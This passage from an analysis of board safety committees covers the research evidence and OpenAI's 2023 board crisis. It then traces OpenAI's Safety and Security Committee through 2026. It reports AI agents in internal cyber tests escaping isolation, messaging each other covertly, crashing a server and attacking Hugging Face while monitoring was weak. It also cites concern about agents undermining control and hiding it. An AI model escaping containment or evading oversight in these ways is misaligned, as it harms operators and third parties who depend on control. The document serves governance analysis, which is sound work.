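|---|---|---|---|
| Employee injury rate | 5.6% lower | 5.9% lower | 8.1% lower |
| Carbon emissions | 1.0% lower | 5.8% lower | 8.8% lower |

Only the two third-year figures are statistically significant by the usual standard, though the first two injury figures come close. The reductions are modest. A company that would have had 100 injuries a year might have 92 to 95. The results held when the researchers matched 1,376 companies that created committees with similar companies in the same country and industry that never did.

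Within a year of setting up a committee, companies had more safety and environmental policies, more training and more executive pay tied to safety and environmental goals. The committees' members had barely more relevant expertise than the rest of the board and were slightly more likely to be company insiders, so any benefit probably came from regular attention to the subject.

In India and South Africa, where the law required such committees, Chu and colleagues found no clear improvement. Perhaps companies that choose to have a committee already want to improve, while those required to have one may do the minimum. The researchers warn that something else about the two countries could explain the result. They also say their study cannot prove that committees cause improvements, because a new committee may be part of a wider change of strategy.

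SafeWork NSW's *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders* likewise reports that, among Australia's 200 largest listed companies, those whose boards had a social responsibility committee tended to have better safety outcomes. Pirazzi Maffiola's *Sustainability-Focused or Unfocused CSR Committees* (2026) examined all the industrial companies listed in Milan and found better environmental performance only where the committee concentrated on sustainability. This is an argument against adding safety to the duties of a committee that covers many other subjects.

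The evidence on independence is mixed. In 2003, new US rules forced some companies, but not others, to make their boards and committees more independent. Guo and Wang compared the two groups (*How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health*, 2024) and found that safety improved at the companies that had to change. Those companies also spent more on safety and became more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. Because the companies did not choose the reform, this is better evidence of cause and effect than most of the research on committees, but it concerns independent directors in general. Pirazzi Maffiola found that companies with an executive chairing the sustainability committee tended to have better environmental performance. An executive may know the operations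 better and find it easier to get things done, which helps when management wants to improve but not when the committee has to refuse management something.

A director's position on the board seems to matter too. According to TUN's *Female Leadership on Corporate Boards Boosts Workplace Safety*, a study of 266 US companies linked women directors to fewer workplace injuries, and the link was stronger when the women held powerful posts on important committees.

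All this research measures injuries, emissions and other things that happen often enough to count, but explosions and dam collapses are too rare to measure this way. Texas City's low injury rate did not indicate the risk of the explosion there. Chu and colleagues also used injury figures that companies had published themselves, and the Massey case showed how false such figures can be. Their broad definition of a committee covered 704 names, some of them about safety, and the results stayed much the same when they left out the safety-related ones. So the study supports giving a board committee responsibility for social and environmental matters, but it does not measure what a safety committee adds.

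### Why failures are easier to see

Inquiries examine disasters, so they give a distorted picture of board safety committees. Imagine 1,000 companies with equally dangerous plants, half of which have a board safety committee. Over ten years, six companies without a committee and two with one have a disaster. Investigators who study those eight companies will see only committees that failed, even though the companies with committees had a third as many disasters.

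Successful committees would leave little to study. If directors persuade managers to postpone a dangerous restart, the plant runs normally and nobody publishes the minutes. Blackbeard became well known because ExxonMobil had spent so much on it, whereas a committee that insisted on a working gauge would probably never appear in a report. The lack of documented stops is therefore weaker evidence against committees than it looks, though it is not evidence for them either.

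Companies also tend to create committees after accidents, as Massey and Exxon did, or because their business is dangerous. In Chu and colleagues' data, about 25 per cent of the records for utilities and 21 per cent for oil, gas and coal companies showed a committee, compared with 2.5 per cent for makers of business equipment. A simple comparison would therefore show that companies with committees pollute more and hurt more people, much as people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who do not.

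Comparing each company with itself removes much of this problem, but it can make committees look more effective than they are. An unusually bad year is usually followed by a more normal one, so a committee that starts work after an accident may get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway. Committee closures can also distort the comparison. About one in six of the committees that Chu and colleagues studied closed at some point, often because the company had dealt with the concerns that led it to form the committee. If those companies remained safe, the good years after the closure would count as years without a committee. When the researchers excluded those years as a check, their main results did not change.

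In a fairer test, researchers would choose companies before anyone knew which would have an accident, then compare what managers proposed with what their boards allowed. They would need confidential board papers from companies that had done nothing wrong, and few companies have a reason to share them.

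## OpenAI: from the dismissal of Sam Altman to a committee that can halt releases

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal were leaving. OpenAI's directors had acted without a disaster to force them, whereas Massey's directors parted with Don Blankenship only after 29 miners had died. Few boards have had as much legal power over a company, and no shareholders could vote OpenAI's directors out, but they could not make the dismissal last.

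OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) six months later. The committee's powers are narrower than the power to dismiss a chief executive, but they may be easier to use.

### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money from investors. Microsoft was by far the largest investor but had no seat on that board.

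The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The non-executive directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever sided with the non-executives, which gave them a majority. In public, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples.

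Examples have since become public, some of them in sworn testimony. In spring 2026, a federal jury in California heard a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who owns a competing AI company. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the charitable mission. Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified.

### What the directors say they had not been told

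OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Former director Toner testified that the board learned of the launch from social media (Daily Journal, 2026). Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that Toner was not surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Toner had concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

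Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied to Toner in *The Economist* in 2024 that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That fairly describes how the launch looked at the time, since hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to become so popular. But the episode also shows the weakness of letting managers decide what is important enough to tell the board, as Pike River's managers did with their methane readings.

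The complaints about safety approvals are more serious. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, a management body that reviewed risky releases. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in *The Optimist* (2025) that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. At about the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. The non-executive directors found out because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned the test.

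Murati said in a recorded deposition that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the joint board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* describes McCauley's testimony about a similar claim involving GPT-4 Turbo. The review was not very rigorous, and Toner recalled its methods becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Still, a director who hears that a model has passed a review, or does not need one, has little reason to ask more about it.

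McCauley also accused Altman of lying to another director by saying that McCauley wanted to remove Toner from the board. Toner had published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), directors also worried that Altman was not disclosing potential conflicts of interest. McCauley told the court that the board's main way of overseeing the for-profit company "was being called into question".

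Toner and McCauley have an interest in defending their decision to dismiss Altman, and their testimony helped Musk's case. Murati is a more persuasive witness on the safety reviews because she had supported Altman's return.

### Altman's side

Altman apologised for part of this in March 2024, writing that he had believed a former board member was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the situation "with more grace and care". At the trial, Musk's lawyer told Altman that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

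Altman rejected the accusation that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity". He argued that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only by moving to a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and that Musk said he would appeal. The jury ruled only on Musk's claims, so it did not decide whether the directors had good reason to dismiss Altman.

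### Why the dismissal lasted five days

On 20 November 2023, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team. The same day, OpenAI employees threatened in an open letter to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised every employee a job. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

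Murati signed too, although the directors had made her interim chief executive. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman texted her during those days to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad". Murati testified that she backed his return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Many employees also had money at stake, since they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

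After the directors removed Altman, they had no way to make the staff stay. If nearly everyone had left for Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled an almost empty company while its former staff built similar models for a company with no charitable mission. Even a director who cared only about safety might have preferred to bring Altman back.

The directors also weakened their own position by not preparing Microsoft or the staff for the decision and not explaining it properly afterwards. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a board that had accused him without giving details. Late on 21 November, the board agreed to Altman's return under a new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

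Refusing to release one model would probably have been much easier to defend than dismissing Altman. Nobody would have lost their job, the directors could have pointed to particular test results, and managers could have kept working on the problem. This is a good argument for giving a committee power over releases even when the board can already dismiss the chief executive.

### The law firm's review

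The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

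OpenAI has cited the finding about product safety in reply to Toner, but the finding only partly answers her. She and McCauley complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews. A board can have no objection to any particular product and still be unable to tell whether the next one is safe. The law firm's criticism of the board's haste is more convincing, since a proper inquiry would have given the staff some evidence to consider. OpenAI did not publish the full findings, so outsiders cannot check what the firm concluded about the disputed approvals for GPT-4.

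### From an advisory committee to an independent one

The board formed the SSC in May 2024, two weeks after Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. The two had jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

| Date | Chair | Other directors on the committee | Formal role |
|---|---|---|---|
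| May 2024 | Bret Taylor | Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Sam Altman | Make recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | Zico Kolter | D'Angelo, Seligman, Paul Nakasone | Oversee safety in development and deployment; delay releases |
| October 2025 | Kolter | Three, including Nakasone | Keep those powers, with a contractual right of approval and commitments to two attorneys general |

The first committee was not independent of the people it oversaw. OpenAI (2024) named five employees as members alongside the directors: the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, and the chief scientist. These employees understood the technology far better than BP's directors understood refineries, but they all worked for Altman, who was also a member. The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, which included several members' own work. Nakasone and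 Kolter joined over the summer. OpenAI had appointed Kolter to the board for his expertise in AI safety.

In September the board made the SSC an independent oversight committee, and Altman and the employees left it. Nakasone used to run US Cyber Command, and Seligman was Sony's general counsel. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI models safe and robust. BP took years to appoint directors with comparable expertise in its own hazards.

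According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the new committee would receive briefings on the safety evaluations for major releases, regular technical reports and reports on models already in use. It would also approve a new framework with criteria for launches. The company's leaders would provide most of the committee's information, although it would also have regular contact with the safety and security teams.

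OpenAI's description left some doubt about whether the committee could act alone. The committee was to oversee launches "along with the full board", including by delaying a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Altman sat on that board. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing the authority to delay a release as the committee's own.

Managers still normally make the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and the SSC "provides oversight of these decisions".

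### What the attorneys general obtained

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its for-profit business. Two state attorneys general could obstruct the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and OpenAI's nonprofit is meant to benefit all of humanity. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets in that state. Jennings began a review in October 2024, and OpenAI changed its plan in 2025 after both offices pressed it to.

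Under the new plan, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time. It also received special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Both attorneys general agreed in late October 2025 not to object, in return for commitments from OpenAI.

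Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can order safeguards and can go as far as stopping a model's release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. For example, if a model scored just below the level at which OpenAI's rules require extra protection against misuse for biological weapons, the committee could refuse the release even if managers showed that they had followed the rules. This power could help prevent the error made at Brumadinho, where the certifiers passed a weak dam by comparing it with a lenient threshold.

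The company and the nonprofit also agreed to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Approval in advance should be a stronger power than the board's ability to reverse decisions under the *Preparedness Framework*. But the right is to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, so it may cover only the kinds of decision the committee was already approving.

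The directors of an ordinary PBC balance profit against the public purpose. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's company directors and SSC members must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. If postponing a model for a month would cost $1 billion in sales but make an attack slightly less likely, they would have to ignore the loss to stockholders. A director who wants to launch on time could probably still find a permitted reason, such as that a delay would help a less careful competitor or leave less money for safety research, since both might affect the mission.

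The SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board, so the company's board cannot abolish it and the company's investors have no vote on its members. The nonprofit must give the California attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Notice is weaker than a veto, but the attorney general would have time to object.

The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. Kolter, the current chair, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, without a vote. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any additional information they get about AI safety and security. This prevents managers from briefing the company's directors while leaving Kolter out. It would not have helped with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, because managers had told none of the non-executive directors about it beforehand.

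**Resources.** The company must give the nonprofit the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On paper, then, the company should not be able to leave the committee short of experts by refusing to pay for them.

Within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

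In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. That slightly understates the change, because before October 2025 OpenAI's board could have weakened the committee at any time. Now California can take a dispute over its agreement with OpenAI to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent.

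### Nine directors on both boards

The critics' main objection is that the nonprofit is supposed to control the company, but almost the same people sit on both boards. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain, the coalition critical of the restructuring, counted ten directors on the nonprofit's board, nine of whom, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Kolter was the only exception, so every other member of the SSC was also a director of the company the committee oversaw.

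In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said, "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here." Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, argued that the committee needed more independence. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the agreements, but that much would depend on who its members were and how they were connected to OpenAI. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked for details of the safeguards for the nonprofit's independence.

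One advantage of having the same directors on both boards is that they know the company's plans, while a committee made up entirely of outsiders might learn of a launch too late to change it. These directors must also consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions in either role, so they should not owe conflicting duties to the nonprofit and to stockholders on those decisions. Their duties can diverge on other matters. The agreement requires yearly training on this, but the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide it.

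Business ties are a separate problem. Not For Private Gain listed six of the ten directors as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer through its Poe service. Of the six, only D'Angelo was on the SSC, so the committee looks more independent than the board as a whole. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

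The overlap matters most if the committee and Altman disagree. The California agreement does not protect the committee's members from removal, and it names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring. If the nonprofit's full board can replace the members, as boards usually can, nine directors of the company could outvote Kolter. They would have to explain themselves to two attorneys general, and perhaps to the company's employees. The employees backed Altman in 2023, but they might react differently to an attempt to remove a safety committee.

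The deadline for a second outside director fell in late October 2026. Paul Christiano had joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC the previous month, with only an observer's seat on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. This appears to meet Delaware's version of the commitment. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a commitment to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who are not on the company's board. California's version refers to a "current" director. If that means someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. The practical difference is small, because a newcomer with no past decisions to defend may be more independent than a director who gives up one of two seats.

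### Part-time members and borrowed staff

The SSC's part-time members appear to have no dedicated staff. This is more surprising because the resources clause gives the nonprofit's board the final say on what the committee reasonably needs. If the committee does lack staff, the nonprofit may not have insisted on them. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for its charitable work, and still had no chief executive in September.

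Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave OpenAI's view of this when asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor said the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Overseeing research takes far fewer people than doing it, so the nonprofit would not need to build a second research laboratory, which would be wasteful. Three or four specialists working for Kolter could read raw test results, talk to the researchers and tell the committee what a management briefing had left out.

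Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, was "cautiously optimistic" about the agreements in 2025, particularly if the committee could hire staff. Calvin said it was too early to know whether the commitments would be "a really big deal" or just "the words on paper". Kolter has since testified that the committee formally requested two release delays, so it has made at least some use of its power over releases.

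### The unpublished terms

OpenAI has not published a full charter for the committee. The agreements refer to a written decision of the nonprofit's board from 15 September 2024 and to the contract that is supposed to contain the approval right. Only a phrase of the decision is public. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, but the public cannot see how many members must agree to halt a release, how quickly the company must comply, or what happens if it refuses.

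The public also does not know what OpenAI counts as "safety and security", a term that determines when the committee's approval is necessary and when directors must ignore profit. Kolter interprets it broadly, and told O'Brien that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons and cyberattacks to chatbots' effects on mental health. A manager in a hurry to release a model might prefer a narrower definition that treats a chatbot's tendency to flatter distressed users as a matter of product quality. Kolter's interpretation is much less useful without support in the contract.

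The scope of the committee's approval right is least clear for training and internal use. The committee oversees safety in "model development and deployment", and development ordinarily includes training. If the approval right covers everything the committee oversees, the company may need its agreement before starting a dangerous training run or giving staff access to a new model. That would give the SSC more authority than any board committee in the industrial cases.

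A narrower reading is also plausible. The agreements expressly allow the committee to halt releases but nothing else, and they present that as the most it can require. Stopping a training run may be more drastic, since it can leave thousands of expensive chips idle. The phrase "consistent with current practice" also favours the narrower reading, because when OpenAI earlier described the committee's power to intervene, it referred to releases.

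The *Preparedness Framework* does not settle whether the SSC can stop a training run. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model, but OpenAI's leaders decide on those safeguards under the committee's oversight. The safest conclusion is that the committee can ask about training and internal use, and can clearly stop a release, but may not be able to stop a training run. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the relevant part of the contract, which would show whether the committee has that power.

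## OpenAI in 2026: what the Safety and Security Committee did

On 12 May 2026, Zico Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which he chairs, had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models at "many other times" by asking for information or more data before its final review. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, he also said the committee had met no pushback.

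This evidence is better than any from the industrial cases. But Kolter could speak only about the period before 12 May, and OpenAI made its hardest decisions of the year after that.

### The two delays

Public sources don't identify the two models or explain why, or for how long, the committee delayed them. Kolter's testimony is consistent with either a three-day wait for the last test results or a three-month wait for a new safeguard. He had a reason to present the committee as effective, since Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. But he was under oath and gave a specific number that OpenAI's own records could have contradicted. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live from the courtroom for The Verge, reported the same two delays.

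It is unclear why OpenAI's managers didn't push back on the committee's two requests for delay. They may accept that the committee has the last word on releases and see no point in arguing, or they may already have had doubts about the two models, in which case the committee changed little. A delay that managers had fought would be stronger evidence of constraint, because it would show that they had wanted to launch sooner. Still, delaying a launch means moving a date that somebody had set, so the two requests probably do count as constraint, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

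The committee's requests for more data may have mattered more. Suppose managers want to launch a model on Thursday, and on Monday the committee asks how it behaves when a user splits a forbidden request across several conversations. If nobody has tested that, the launch may slip by a week without a vote to stop it. John Dow, who chaired Pike River's board, could have used the same method by asking for the consultant's reports.

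This works only if the committee sees a model before its launch. Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that it usually does. According to OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices*, for example, the committee and the full board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, which OpenAI released that September. It is much less clear whether the committee reviews anything before a training run or a dangerous test.

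The main decisions after Kolter's testimony are listed below. OpenAI announced most of them in the company's name, without identifying who made them.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it, as far as is public | The committee's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Resume cybersecurity tests after agents crashed a server | Employees | None |
| 21 July | Investigate the Hugging Face incident | The company | Oversight of the investigation |
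| 7 August | Slow work on the Astra model | The company | None |
| August | Pause some training for two weeks and hold back the largest run | The company; its chief scientist explained the decision | None |
| 28 August | Restart the largest run | The company | None |
| Early September | Release GPT-6 Astra | The company | None, though a final review is likely |
| 20 September | Pause training and evaluation of the most capable models | The company; Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote about its cost | None |
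| 28 September | Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | The company | None |
| Mid-November | Release GPT-6.2 Astra | The company | None, though a final review is likely |

### The decision to resume testing

In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

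Besides the two employees who e-mailed executives about weak monitoring, other people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble. On 12 May, the day Kolter testified, AI agents that the company meant to keep apart began exchanging messages. A team noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. One employee admitted afterwards that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

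Not For Private Gain could not determine whether the SSC was told about any of this or played any part in the decisions that led to the attack.

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly and reported it to law enforcement. No reporting line to the board could have helped during that week, because management did not know either.

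The committee could have made more difference on 7 July. A company can wait a few days for its directors' answer before it restarts tests that have just gone wrong. If the SSC's approval right extends to testing, it could have required its agreement before any restart after a containment failure. A phone call with Kolter would have been enough. He might have asked whether anyone was monitoring the models' reasoning during the tests, and nobody was. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki later explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The directors were unlikely to estimate the model's abilities better than Pachocki, but they could have insisted that monitoring stay on regardless of the estimate.

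This judgement relies partly on hindsight. A company that runs thousands of agents sees odd behaviour all the time, and a committee of four part-time directors could not study every crashed server. The messages in May may have looked like a curiosity. But by 7 July the company had enough to justify a call to the committee: unexplained communication, a suspicious pattern linked to a particular set of tests, and a server that the agents had brought down.

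### Who investigates the overseers

OpenAI said on 21 July that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident, which is the committee's only publicly known role in it. Oversight by a board committee is sensible because the investigators would otherwise answer only to the executives whose decisions they were examining.

The committee's directors were overseeing an inquiry into a system of oversight that included them. The investigation should cover whether anyone had told them about the earlier failures and, if so, what they did in response. If nobody had, it should cover why not, and whether they had ever asked to hear about such failures. Vale's board partly avoided this problem after the Brumadinho dam collapse by giving the investigation to a committee led by a retired Supreme Court judge.

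OpenAI did let outsiders examine part of the evidence. On 26 August, the day OpenAI published its technical report, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a short independent investigation of how the agents had behaved and reasoned. Because the investigation was about the agents, it could not establish what the directors knew. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the committee informed and what the committee had done.

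The committee was also losing some of the people it relied on for information. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. Later in July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which the company disputes. At the trial in May, Kolter had listed that team among several groups working on safety, with about 200 people in total. Lopatto and Field reported that when he was asked about two safety teams OpenAI had closed earlier, he said other teams were doing some of their research. The same may be true of the preparedness work. A director would still want to know who now writes that team's part of the briefing, and whether that person is as free to give a pessimistic assessment.

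### The August slowdown

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code and then decided, one workload at a time, what else could resume.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might have reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later the company disclosed the two-week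 training pause and the hold on its largest run, and said it would rewrite the framework.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research from these measures. The new monitoring uses extra computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models consume. OpenAI accepted these burdens, so it was not ignoring safety. But it did not credit the SSC with the slowdown, and the committee may have pressed for all of it or may only have read about it in a briefing afterwards.

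The committee might also have helped indirectly. In 2024 OpenAI gave it the job of approving a framework with criteria for launches, and the company slowed Astra down partly because that framework requires safeguards at the Critical level. No public document shows that the directors insisted on this requirement in advance, but if they did, they deserve some credit for the August slowdown even if nobody consulted them that month.

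By August, the framework was out of date. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year but had last updated it in April 2025. The company had also planned to update it before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version did not set out the safeguards such a model would need, but Astra reached that level first. The framework still did not record that the SSC now belonged to the nonprofit and could require safety measures.

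Managers and the internal Safety Advisory Group were mainly responsible for keeping the framework up to date. But an annual review is one of the easiest things for a board committee to enforce. It has a due date, and a director can tell whether it has happened without knowing anything about cyberattacks. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* weaker because it provides only that the company may seek outside input, while the older framework provided for independent testing. The newer framework is also the one OpenAI can be fined for breaking under California law. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC approved it.

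Brianna Rosen, a security researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that effective pacing "cannot be improvised during a crisis", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, thought the new measures would probably stop the current generation of agents from causing harm if OpenAI implemented them well, but he was less sure that OpenAI could keep up as its models improved. Planning for the next generation suits directors, who meet occasionally and aren't responsible for running a launch.

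### Releasing the first Critical model

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level but concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September.

This was probably the most important release decision the SSC had faced. The committee had clear authority to stop the release, and if the "final review" that Kolter described is routine, the directors considered the release and either agreed or did not object. They had just a few weeks. On 7 August the company knew only that it could not rule out a Critical rating.

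The test results that OpenAI published give some idea of what the directors may have seen:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses forbidden cyber requests disguised to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to attack surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task | 56% of tests | No attempts |

These are large improvements, and the second test was modelled on the Hugging Face incident. At first, OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A director could reasonably have voted for the release.

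But the directors still had plenty to ask about. At a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, the model fails to refuse about one disguised request in 12, and some other safeguard has to catch it. The second test covered only one kind of misconduct, and a model that has learned to avoid one kind may still attempt another. On the day OpenAI published its results, The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more capable but harder to monitor. Not For Private Gain treated this as a rumour. If the report was true, the committee needed to know how much less effective monitoring would be, because the lack of monitoring had mattered so much in July. Astra's own evaluators could have told the directors, provided the directors could talk to them without a manager present.

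The committee also had the power to require managers to finish rewriting the framework before the launch, a condition that would have been easy to state and check. As late as 28 September, OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The company therefore released its first Critical model with safeguards that it had designed for that release and assessed itself. Those safeguards may have been excellent, but the framework contained no written standard against which the SSC could check them.

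### Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano announced on 9 September that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, but stressed that these figures were subjective and did not come from a precise model.

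Christiano gave two reasons for his concern. AI systems may soon be able to do AI research themselves, which could make them improve very quickly. Developers also train agents to maximize reward, and an agent trained this way might learn to undermine human control and hide what it has done. He thought recent incidents showed that this danger was more than theoretical. He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and he listed slowing development among the things a developer can do alone. He said that his fellow committee members took these issues seriously, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular.

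Christiano's appointment strengthens the committee's expertise. Kolter knows how to make models robust, and Christiano has spent years studying whether a model will do what its developers want, which was the issue in July.

It may also have strengthened the committee's independence. A director who has publicly called the present level of risk unacceptable will find it awkward to approve a release without good evidence. Resigning would also send a clear signal, because if Christiano left the SSC, people would ask which model he had objected to. When two directors resigned from Massey's board, shareholders had little reason to connect their departure with methane.

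However, he is one of about five committee members and can be outvoted, and managers still control most of what he reads. OpenAI's next two acts of restraint came within three weeks of his arrival, so it can easily get credit for them even if they would have happened anyway.

### A second pause and a model held back

On 20 September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October and was broader than the August one, which had applied to certain kinds of training.

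The comparison with July is encouraging. OpenAI resumed testing three days after agents crashed a server in July, but it stopped for 11 days after a less harmful failure in September. A more assertive committee could explain the change, but so could embarrassment or the monitoring introduced in August, which may have caught the problem sooner. Altman and Brockman later wrote that pausing hurt OpenAI competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of their post. They used this to argue for rules that would bind every developer. It also supports giving the decision to directors who must disregard stockholders' interests on safety, but the summary attributes the pause to the company.

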